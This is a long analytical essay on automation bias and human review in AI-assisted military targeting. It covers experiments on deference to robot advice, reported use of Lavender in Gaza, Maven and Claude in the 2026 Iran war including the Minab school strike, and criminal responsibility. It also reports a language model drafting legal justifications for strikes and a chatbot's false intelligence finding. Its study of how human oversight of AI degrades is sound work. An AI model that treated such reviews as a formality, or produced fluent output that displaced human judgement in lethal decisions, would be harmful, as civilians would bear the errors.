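Holbrook and colleagues did not include a human adviser, so their results can't show whether people would have given way as readily to another person. The robot also gestured and made remarks such as "I don't agree", which puts social pressure on people that a label on a map does not. The second experiment used virtual robots that looked more or less human. People trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike, but they gave way in most disagreements whichever version they saw. The researchers did not intend the memory task to imitate how a military identifies targets.

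People who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies, which means participants were more reluctant to be talked into a strike than out of one. By contrast, Skitka's students preferred action when they imagined running a nuclear power station.

### Advice about whose lives to save

A reviewer may also receive advice on the value judgement that follows identification. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) tested such advice with 62 American military cadets who had spent three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

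The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Their options, on a five-point scale, ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths, to the reverse, with about 4 million. The assistant recommended sacrificing the civilians, which meant the fewest deaths overall. Of the cadets with the robot, 48.8 per cent changed their answer, as did 47.6 per cent of those with the person.

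The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers died. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

The dilemma had no correct answer, so none of these changes was an error, and the results can't show how often cadets catch bad advice. The cadets quickly changed back, which suggests that the advice had not altered their values much. They may also have felt expected to reconsider, because they were asked the same question three times with a new recommendation each time. But about half of them moved towards killing more civilians after a trusted assistant recommended it, and a reviewer in a real strike may hear only one recommendation.

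The experiment found little difference between the robot and the person, but with groups of 41 and 21, the margin of error on that difference is about 26 percentage points either way. The experiment could easily have missed a large preference for one or the other.

### What the differences in design explain

| People tested | Stakes in the scenario | Deadline | What the researchers measured | Direction of the result |
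|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Strikes, some with high collateral damage | None mentioned in the abstract | Approval of strikes, by source | Less willing to approve with AI than with human intelligence |
| 236 West Point cadets and 702 young adults | Telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones | 10 or 7 seconds | Changed answers after right or wrong advice | Wrong AI advice misled cadets about half as often as civilians |
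| 9,000 adults in nine countries | The same aircraft task | 10 or 7 seconds | Changed answers after advice | Reliance varied with background in AI |
| 135 people with a robot adviser | Simulated missile strikes that might kill children | None on the decision | Changed answers after random advice | Gave way in most disagreements |
| 62 American cadets with a robot or human assistant | An imaginary war with millions of deaths | None mentioned | Changed moral choices after advice | About half moved, at similar rates for robot and human |

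Some of the disagreement comes from whether people could check the advice. A West Point cadet could look at the tail of the aircraft again, while a person in the drone task could only try to remember a symbol shown for two-thirds of a second. On the rough figures above, wrong advice made cadets give up about 10 per cent of their right answers, compared with about 53 per cent in the drone task. Training and the robot's presence may each account for part of that difference. Still, a strike reviewer with clear video is closer to the cadet's position, while one with a blurred image and a vague memory of last week's briefing is closer to that of the person in the drone task.

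Whether the advice favors or opposes a strike also matters. As Shereshevsky describes the Israeli experiments, the intelligence supported a strike, so participants would tend to refuse it whether they doubted the software or feared for civilians. In Holbrook's drone task, the robot advised against strikes as well as for them. Someone determined not to kill civilians would resist the robot when it labeled a target "enemy" and obey when it labeled one "civilian", and the experimenters would count the obedience as a reversal. That may partly explain why high stakes were associated with distrust in the Israeli study and with deference in the drone task.

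In the aircraft and drone tasks, people also committed to an answer before they saw any advice. The luggage experiments suggested that this order matters. Strike reviewers usually see the software's label first, so they might follow wrong advice more often than these cadets did.

A study published by the Australian Army Research Centre raises another possibility, that people may simply not use the advice. The researchers recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, instead of relying on a survey. Input from an AI system made no detectable difference to participants' choices, and the researchers concluded that people may not always consider such a tool's data at all. An effect can also go undetected because the experiment is too small, or because the AI recommends what people would have done anyway. But a busy soldier who never looks at the recommendation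 shows neither automation bias nor a considered distrust of algorithms, and a survey that displays the recommendation in the middle of the screen would not reveal this behavior.

### What remains in conflict

The experiments have so far given mixed results on whether soldiers treat a machine's advice differently from a person's. The Israeli participants preferred advice from a person, while West Point cadets treated the two the same. The young civilians in the aircraft task leaned very slightly towards the AI, but that could have been chance. Kahn and colleagues report that the differences between kinds of advice were statistically significant in the full sample of 9,000.

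The Israeli personnel may have been reacting to what they knew or had heard about their own military's targeting software, whereas the cadets were looking at silhouettes of aircraft, with no civilians involved. Or the gap may be so small that only a sample of 2,000 could reveal it. The published approval rates would help distinguish these explanations, but they would not show who was right to be suspicious.

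None of these experiments establishes how time pressure affects trust either. The aircraft task had a short deadline, but the time limit and the obscured features both varied with difficulty, so either could have caused a worse score. The advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was also wrong about half the time, much more often than any military would knowingly tolerate.

In a better test, experimenters would plant errors in some real strike files and randomly label each recommendation as coming from software or from an analyst. Some recommendations would be to hold fire. Participants would have to find the evidence for themselves, under both a generous deadline and a short one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50 and 60 per cent, the experimenters would need about 390 wrong proposals under each label. With a sample as large as the Israeli one,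 planting one error per person could yield about a thousand under each label, enough to compare the two deadlines as well.

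## What do the wars in Gaza and Iran show about human review?

Investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had tapes of the radar data and many of the crew's button presses. Nobody has published comparable records for AI-assisted strikes in Gaza or Iran. The public has interviews with unnamed officers, official denials, leaks from an unreleased inquiry, and reporters' own investigations using satellite images and witness accounts.

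A satellite image can show when a wall went up. An unnamed officer can describe how his own unit worked, but his account can't show how the whole army worked, and officers who were troubled by the work may be more likely to talk. The wish to avoid blame also affects what people say. Someone who approved a bad strike may prefer to fault the software, and the company that sells it may prefer to fault the data.

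Many outlets also repeat the same leak. Most public information about the American inquiry into a strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, comes from one Bloomberg investigation. Articles that repeat it do not independently confirm it, just as several Patriot screens showing the same false missile would not confirm that the missile was real.

### Twenty seconds for a name

Lavender is an Israeli program that marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024, the army relied almost completely on the program in the first weeks of the Gaza war, when Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and their homes, for possible air strikes. The article's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war, according to an extract on Progressive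 Hub.

Another program, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. According to an earlier +972 report, relayed by The Conversation, it generates targets "almost automatically", and one former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said before the war that people used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 in a day, half of which the military attacked. The military didn't necessarily reject the other half, because it may leave a valid target alone for many reasons.

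The magazine's sources described very little review of Lavender's names. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). Officers did not have to check why Lavender had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. At that pace, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

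The army assumed that the groups' fighters were men, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Checking for women could catch that kind of error and almost no other. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gives the reported error rate as 10 per cent. The magazine's sources traced this figure to a manual check of several hundred names about two weeks into the war, after which the army authorised the program's wide use. If the rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Suppose that 100 of them were women. A reviewer who did exactly what the officer described would catch those 100 and approve the other 3,600, a catch rate of less than 3 per cent. (The army did not bomb everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths.)

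The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The number of people in a house was sometimes estimated crudely. Software took the number who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people, although the house might have been empty or full of relatives from elsewhere.

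### What the military and the Post say

The Israeli military says the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, the military called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' account could also be true, because a busy unit can be under orders to examine each target independently and still spend 20 seconds on it.

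Kahn and colleagues, who ran the aircraft experiment with West Point cadets, think the account of reviews lasting only seconds is probably incorrect. Citing The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, they point instead to thresholds that commanders set. The Post reported that an officer had to sign off on the software's recommendations. It also reported that, at the start of the war, the military cut the human intelligence needed to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two items to one, and that the number of civilian deaths it would accept had risen. One soldier said some troops attacked people without any corroboration.

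That reporting supports what Kahn and colleagues say about the thresholds better than what they say about the seconds spent on review. Finding even one corroborating item should take longer than checking whether a name is a man's, so a unit that followed the rule did more than the officer described. But the soldier's account suggests that some units did not follow it.

Officers have described very short reviews early in the Gaza war, and the Israeli military has released no records that would confirm or refute their accounts. Nobody outside the military knows how common such reviews were or how long the practice lasted. The claim that reviewers trusted Lavender too much is an inference. An officer may approve a name in 20 seconds because he trusts the system's output, because he has orders to approve it, or because he doesn't much care whether it is right.

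### A loose rule or a trusting reviewer

Suppose the software marks a junior militant who is at home with 12 civilian relatives, and a commander has set a limit of up to 15 civilian deaths for such a strike. The reviewer spends an hour on the case, confirms who he is, counts the relatives correctly and approves the strike. She has not deferred to the machine, but 12 civilians die because the commander's limit allows it.

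Now suppose the software has confused the militant with another man of the same name. A file on the reviewer's screen gives a different date of birth, but she doesn't open it. Her failure to check is automation bias, and it would remain if the commander lowered the limit. With a limit of zero, she would refuse the strike while the relatives were present, but she would still approve it when the man was alone.

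The two causes make each other worse. If a reviewer mistakenly approves a strike on an innocent man, it kills one civilian if he is alone, but 13 if he is at home with 12 relatives and a limit of 15 permits the strike.

An officer who adopts a list without checking it because his commanders told him to is obeying a policy, even if his approvals look just like those of someone who trusts the machine. According to +972, the commanders knew from a sample that about one name in ten was wrong, and went ahead. They may have misjudged the machine, or they may have judged it correctly and accepted the deaths. If they accepted the deaths, training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little good unless the order changed too. A 2021 book by the pseudonymous General Y.S. suggests that some officers wanted faster approval well before the war. He described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving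 targets, as quoted in the Progressive Hub extract.

Investigators could separate these causes with records that a targeting system could keep.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The orders in force each day, including required checks and limits on civilian deaths | Whether the reviewer broke a strict rule or followed a loose one |
| A log of what the reviewer opened and for how long | Whether she looked for evidence against the proposal |
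| The contrary evidence that existed, and who could see it | Whether she ignored the evidence or never had it |
| Rejected proposals, with reasons | Whether review stopped anything, and which errors it caught |
| Comparable proposals from human analysts | Whether she checked the software's proposals less carefully |

If civilian deaths rose and fell with the casualty limit while reviewers kept catching the same share of wrong identifications, the limit would be the main cause of the change. If reviewers under the same orders opened the raw intelligence for analysts' proposals but not for Lavender's, automation bias would be the better explanation, unless Lavender had proved more accurate. No records that would show either pattern in Gaza are public.

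### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by the end of the first month. The monthly average was about 430 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports 13,500 American strikes and says the Maven Smart System supported almost all of them. "Supported" could mean that Maven proposed a target or only that it handled the paperwork.

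*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) describes the software's role in the most detail. Maven classified targets and recommended weapons. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, ranked the targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike.

Receiving a drafted justification could change how a legal adviser reviews a strike. An adviser who writes the justification herself must ask what the building is and how anyone knows. If she is given a fluent draft, she may check only that it cites the right rules, which it can do even when it is based on a wrong database entry. This risk is plausible, but nobody has reported how American lawyers used the drafts or how often they rejected one.

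Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said that people kept the final authority over what to strike and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. In March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school in Minab as a target and whether a person had verified that target.

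### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on the first day of the Iran war. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg article that appeared in the Los Angeles Times, is the fullest account of the American inquiry. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children.

Other counts differ. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). Later in March, The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* gave at least 175 dead, and Military Times gave at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials. In early April, the prosecutor in Minab announced a final figure of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre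 Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the 156 dead as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a pregnant teacher's unborn child. The United States has not confirmed any toll.

Accounts of the timing also conflict. A caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* put two strikes about 40 minutes apart. A teacher quoted in Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* remembered hearing two sounds at once, and a munitions specialist who examined images for Reuters thought the strikes were simultaneous or nearly so. If 40 minutes separated them, someone might have had time to look at the damage and stop the second missile. If they were nearly simultaneous, reviewers had to find the mistake before the launch.

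The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances separated it from the compound. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. But the American targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility, and a preliminary inquiry in March blamed outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

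According to Bloomberg, at least one American analyst spotted changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database. The site's classification was therefore wrong for years before anyone was working under time pressure.

A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", Common Dreams reports. Collateral damage estimation offers little protection against this kind of error, because analysts estimate the harm to people and buildings around the target, and here the school was the target.

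### Did AI pick the school?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound would have been on a list of fixed targets that people had built over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. They believed analysts had missed changes in the images, as well as information about the school that anyone could have found online. AI might have done better, since it can search much more material than a person.

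Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. They did not say whether the software or the staff had moved it up the list. Preparing such lists used to take hours, and Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes.

Both accounts can be right. People probably entered the school in the database as a military site, and Maven may then have helped turn that old entry into a target for that morning. No public evidence shows that AI found the school or judged it to be military. Military Times's report that Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60 per cent of the time has little relevance here, because recognising a vehicle in an image is a different task from knowing what a building is used for.

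### What the reviewers did

Bloomberg's strongest evidence of automation bias is that some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. If a reviewer took the absence of a warning to mean that the data had been checked, she made an omission error. Palantir, Maven's main contractor, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

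The officials did not say whether the people who expected warnings were the ones who reviewed the school. It is not public who the reviewers were, how long they took, or whether their screens showed the date of the imagery. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, the sources said, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

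A reviewer could have made the same mistake without any AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for an arms agency and the databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Larry Lewis, who worked on the 2010 study of civilian casualties, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He also said that AI which copies existing tasks can make that kind of error faster.

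Time pressure probably made the old entry harder to catch. The officials said that the order for an overwhelming assault compressed the time for finalising targets. The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but they could have left a fixed building that had been there for years for a later day. A web search would also have taken just a minute or two, so this explanation, too, remains an inference until someone shows which check the reviewers lacked time for.

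Centcom has since added public data sources on where civilians are and made dozens of adjustments to Maven, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian relay of a Bloomberg report. AI now helps check what a building is used for. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Palantir's new functions have already caught some anomalies, but some officials warn that another strike like the one in Minab is still likely.

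### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

In March the Pentagon appointed a general from outside Centcom to lead a formal investigation. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays CNN's reporting. As with the airline pilots in Mosier's experiment, the service members' memories may be less reliable than any logs Maven kept.

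Officials told Bloomberg that the report on the Iran school strike had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, indicated that the Pentagon would hold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon still had not released the findings by 26 November, O'Connor reports.

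A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of the investigation's completion. That deadline may have little effect as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. These are informed opinions, and neither article gives a measured review time for any strike in Iran.

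### From ten people to one

The Pentagon had also lost most of the staff whose job was to assess the risk to civilians. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that mapped where civilians were, judged how many might be present and proposed less dangerous ways to strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth cut the headcount across several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. Centcom's team went from ten people to one.

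No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. The cuts were partly why, but officials told Bloomberg that someone had also decided to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory.

Mapping civilian buildings might have saved the school. A person doing that is more likely to come across a school's website than a person checking a list of military buildings, and has less reason to accept the database's label. But Bloomberg's sources were unsure whether the usual checks would have raised questions about this site. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 1,000 targets takes 167 hours, or almost 17 hours for each member of a team of ten. The old team could have done that over several days of planning. One person would have needed about three weeks of eight-hour days, so she could have examined only a small part of the list.

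The cuts also make mistakes harder to study afterwards. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. Centcom says it takes the problem seriously, and in October it held a symposium with technical experts and foreign allies on reducing civilian harm.

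### A chatbot's error in an analyst's report

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported a case from the war with Iran in which people caught an AI error. An analyst at a US special operations command had put information from a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which relays CNN's report, the chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and produced the false finding that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and circulated it.

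The military was preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel ready to board and aircraft in the air, when officials took a closer look at the report. They found that the analyst had written it with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

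Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the case would appear to be a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst. If the manifest plainly listed something harmless and the analyst passed on the chatbot's answer anyway, the analyst made a commission error. But nobody has published the manifest, and if its wording was ambiguous, the analyst may have had little to check the answer against.

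The label is a poorer fit for the officials who prepared the boarding, because they received what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague and treated it as one. The computer's guess gained authority by appearing in an analyst's report, the reverse of what happened on the Vincennes, where a sailor's guess gained authority by appearing on a computer screen. A reviewer's wariness of AI doesn't help if nobody tells her that AI wrote the text. Officials said that the government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

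Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the data came from.

The reason officials looked again isn't public. They may have followed a rule that requires a check before boarding a foreign ship, or one person may have had a doubt. If it was a rule, the military could apply it to other operations. The officials could also still call off the boarding after the aircraft had taken off, an option that reviewers of a missile strike lack. The case became known because someone caught the error. A false report that led to a strike on an empty building might never have come to light, so this one success doesn't show how often reviewers catch errors.

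## Does a person who approves in seconds still decide?

An Israeli officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each name. He had the authority to refuse, but critics of such reviews doubt that he decided anything. They argue that judging the risk to civilians means weighing evidence, which requires time and access to it, and that a reviewer with neither can only confirm what the software proposes, which in effect leaves the decision to the software.

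If they are right, an army can follow its own rule that a human must approve every strike and still kill people whose cases nobody has judged.

### Testing the argument

Proportionality has no formula, so someone has to weigh the evidence about civilians, but that person need not be the one who approves the strike. Suppose a commander puts an air-defence battery in automatic mode and limits it to objects that fly faster than any airliner can. He has weighed the danger to airliners in advance, probably more calmly than an operator could with ten seconds left. But such a rule can fail in cases its author did not foresee. Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also set in advance, and a descending Tornado jet met them. A reviewer also cannot learn from a general rule that a clinic opened next to the target last week.

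Experts may also need very little time to decide. The psychologist Gary Klein found in the 1980s that experienced fire commanders often recognise the kind of fire they face and act without comparing options. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, a well-known sceptic about intuition, agreed that quick judgements can be trusted when events follow regular patterns that people have learned from feedback. The West Point cadets had ten seconds or less to classify an aircraft, yet they seem to have rejected most of the AI's wrong recommendations and few of its correct ones.

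The cadets, though, could see the wings and tail, and had practised with feedback. A strike reviewer seldom learns which of her approvals were wrong, and nobody can tell from the outline of an apartment block how many families live inside. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, cite Kahneman's finding that people who think fast tend to treat information they can't see as if it did not exist. The reviewer sees the software's proposal on the screen, but the reasons to doubt it may be in another file, and more time wouldn't help if she can't open it.

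A quick approval may also follow hours of work by other people. A general who signs in 30 seconds, after his staff have spent two days on the warehouse, is relying on people who weighed the evidence. The length of his review matters less than whether anyone checked the information that turned out to be wrong. People had worked on the list that included the Minab site for years, and the entry for the school was still out of date. Software can also remove the earlier work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, commissioned the report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* from Arthur Holland Michel. In its comments on the report, the ICRC warns that one system may merge several steps that people used to take separately, leaving the user to judge only whether to rely on it.

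A hurried reviewer can still catch some errors. Even in 20 seconds, she may notice a woman's name on a list of supposed male fighters. Her pattern of rejections is a better test of judgement than her speed. If she rejects wrong proposals more often than correct ones, she is exercising some judgement.

The conclusion that the software decides also overlooks the commanders who, on +972's account, chose to use Lavender despite its known error rate. That was a decision about policy, but perhaps nobody judged whether a particular man in a particular house was a fighter. In such a case, it would be more accurate to say that nobody decides about the individual strike. The critics' argument holds for a reviewer who has no evidence, no earlier human work on the case and no suitable rule to apply, but it doesn't show that a decision made in seconds is never a real one.

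### What human approval is for

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving each strike. The British group Article 36 used it to distinguish real control from merely pressing a button. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to decision-support systems, where a person does approve each strike. They want that person to catch the machine's failures, be able to answer for the result, and exercise moral judgement. A reviewer who cannot do these things provides what they call "a procedural façade of control".

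They also distinguish an inherent shortage of time, such as the 30 minutes or less before a nuclear missile lands, from an induced one. Their example of an induced shortage is Gaza, where an intelligence source told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Faster software may not solve even an inherent shortage, because checking whether its warning is real uses some of the time it saves.

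Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts study how weapons practices create norms. *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) argues that decades of automation in air defence have lowered the standard of human control that states accept. Operators may not understand how the system classifies a track, may have a poor picture of what is around them, and may lack time to question the result. Because states treat this as normal, it becomes a precedent for new weapons without anyone having openly agreed to it.

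The precedent is weaker for attacks on fixed targets, which lack the deadline that an incoming missile sets. Armies can also reverse a practice, as the US Army partly did when it gave Patriot a control that requires operators to consent to each engagement. But Bode and Watts describe how standards spread, and a practice can spread to situations where its original justification doesn't apply.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements, such as whether a building is a military objective or whether the expected harm is excessive. They may use software to inform those judgements, but the ICRC considers that relying solely on one system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess the information available from all sources. On this view, a rushed approval may be unlawful even if the target turns out to be a real launcher, because the fault lies in how the reviewer made the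 decision.

### Not looking, and looking but deferring

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the machine without checking the available evidence. In the strong form, she has seen contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway. In the case of the lorry, a weakly biased reviewer approves the strike without opening the video, while a strongly biased one watches the men unload sacks of flour and still approves it because the software is usually right.

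The three philosophers, at Delft University of Technology, compare the weak form to negligence. They object to the strong form because it displaces the judgement the reviewer is there to exercise. In their view, she owes the people in danger a reason specific to their case, and the system's good record is not enough. They even consider a wrong strike that results from such deference more troubling than the same strike by a machine openly authorised to fire.

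That last claim is hard to accept if the machine really is more accurate than the person. A good record is a reason to believe a label, just as doctors have reason to believe a blood test they couldn't perform themselves. But it doesn't cancel what the reviewer has seen. Suppose the label "launcher" is right 95 per cent of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. Suppose also that men are ten times as likely to be unloading sacks from a flour lorry as from a launcher. The sacks then reduce the odds:

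19 ÷ 10 = 1.9 to 1, or a probability of about 66 per cent

The figures are illustrative. A reviewer who has seen the sacks and acts as if the probability were still 95 per cent is deferring too much to the software. One who accepts 66 per cent still has to decide whether that is high enough to justify killing someone, and she can't settle that from the software's record.

The evidence for strong automation bias is mixed. Jovchevski and colleagues count as evidence the pathologists who switched from a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing the AI's. But the pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier, so they may not have known that they were overruling themselves. A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues provides better evidence. Players in a trust game judged from a partner's record whether he would cooperate. Among those who thought it very likely that he wouldn't,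 6 per cent in the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44 per cent of those who received encouraging advice labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. However, no lives were at stake, and the Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* showed the opposite tendency.

The Delft philosophers write that if officers using Lavender had no reasonable chance to verify a name, the resulting deaths came from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. That places the fault with whoever decided how quickly officers had to approve targets.

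### When a machine might do better

Some people argue that well-tested software would protect civilians better than hurried people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long made a version of this case, arguing that a machine doesn't fear for its own life, so it can wait where a soldier would shoot. The ICRC acknowledges the claim that decision-support systems can help commanders comply with the law by analysing more information faster. Jovchevski and colleagues also accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it clearly outperforms people at a task they can't check at all or can't check in a reasonable time.

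Suppose that 90 civilian lorries pass a checkpoint, and hurried soldiers working alone would mistake seven of them for launchers while software would mistake two. Using the software instead of the soldiers' judgement would spare five lorries. Adding a reviewer who can only accept or reject the software's proposals cannot raise the number of mistakes above two, and may lower it. The case for removing her therefore has to rest on other risks, such as that she may reject strikes on real launchers that are later used to kill people, take too long, or give commanders an excuse to buy worse software because "a human checks it".

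The argument is stronger for letting software stop a strike, which doesn't require letting it fire. If a frightened crew wants to shoot and the system has good evidence that the target is an airliner, a veto could save everyone on board.

The "well tested" condition is also hard to meet in war. The ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers do not anticipate, and that enemies will try to deceive them. A system that made two mistakes among 90 lorries last year may make more once the enemy starts putting launchers in flour lorries.

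### Who answers for a wrong strike?

In *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (2023), Antonio Coco, a law lecturer at the University of Essex, shows why criminal law may not hold anyone responsible for a strike even with a person in the loop. Coco gives the example of a drone that misidentifies a civilian car as an enemy military vehicle, and an operator who approves its request to fire.

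Under the statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC), the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent and knowledge. The operator must have meant to target civilians, but she thought she was approving an attack on soldiers. An honest mistake of fact is a defence even if it is unreasonable, so the more she trusted the machine, the stronger her defence. Judges may, however, take a wildly unreasonable belief as a sign that she didn't really hold it.

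On Coco's reading, the separate crime of launching a disproportionate attack doesn't cover an operator who never weighed the civilian harm, because the court's rules require the accused to have actually judged that harm to be clearly excessive.

Recklessness is a lower standard, covering someone who foresees that a result may happen and accepts the possibility. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied it to attacks on civilians. An operator who suspected that the car was civilian and approved the strike anyway could be guilty, but one who never doubted the label probably would not be. Negligence requires only that she took less care than a reasonable person in her position would have, whether or not she noticed the risk. The ICC statute doesn't cover a merely negligent operator, but a country could criminalize negligence in its own law.

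Combining Coco's analysis with the Delft distinction gives a rough idea of how the reviewer of the lorry strike might fare.

| Standard | She never opened the video | She saw the sacks and trusted the label |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and knowledge | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, if she honestly believed the label |
| Recklessness | Probably not guilty, if she never suspected an error | Possibly guilty, if she saw the risk and accepted it |
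| Negligence | Possibly guilty, if a reasonable reviewer would have looked | Possibly guilty, if a reasonable reviewer would have refused |

Some lawyers would treat wilful blindness as knowledge, so a reviewer who suspected the truth and avoided confirming it could not claim ignorance. According to Coco, no ICC judgment has adopted that reading. Even if one did, the reviewer might still lack the intent to attack civilians.

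A negligence offence could punish the wrong person. If an order limited a reviewer to 20 seconds per name, a court would take that limit into account when judging her. The more obvious defendant is the commander who gave the order. But a commander's liability usually depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, and there may be no crime if the reviewers lacked the required state of mind. A minority of scholars would hold commanders liable without a subordinate's crime, but courts have not supported this so far.

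Prosecutors could instead treat the commander as having committed the crime himself. Amoroso and colleagues argue that using a system known to be wrong in about 10 per cent of cases means accepting a "virtual certainty" of hitting people who are not lawful targets. They believe this could make both the state and individuals responsible. The argument is forceful because a commander who approves 1,000 of the system's names knows that roughly 100 are wrong, even if he can't say which. But it is hard to say what error rate should make him a criminal, since human analysts also make mistakes at some known rate, and few lawyers would call every commander who relies on them a criminal. It would presumably matter what he did to reduce the errors and whether he could have checked more.

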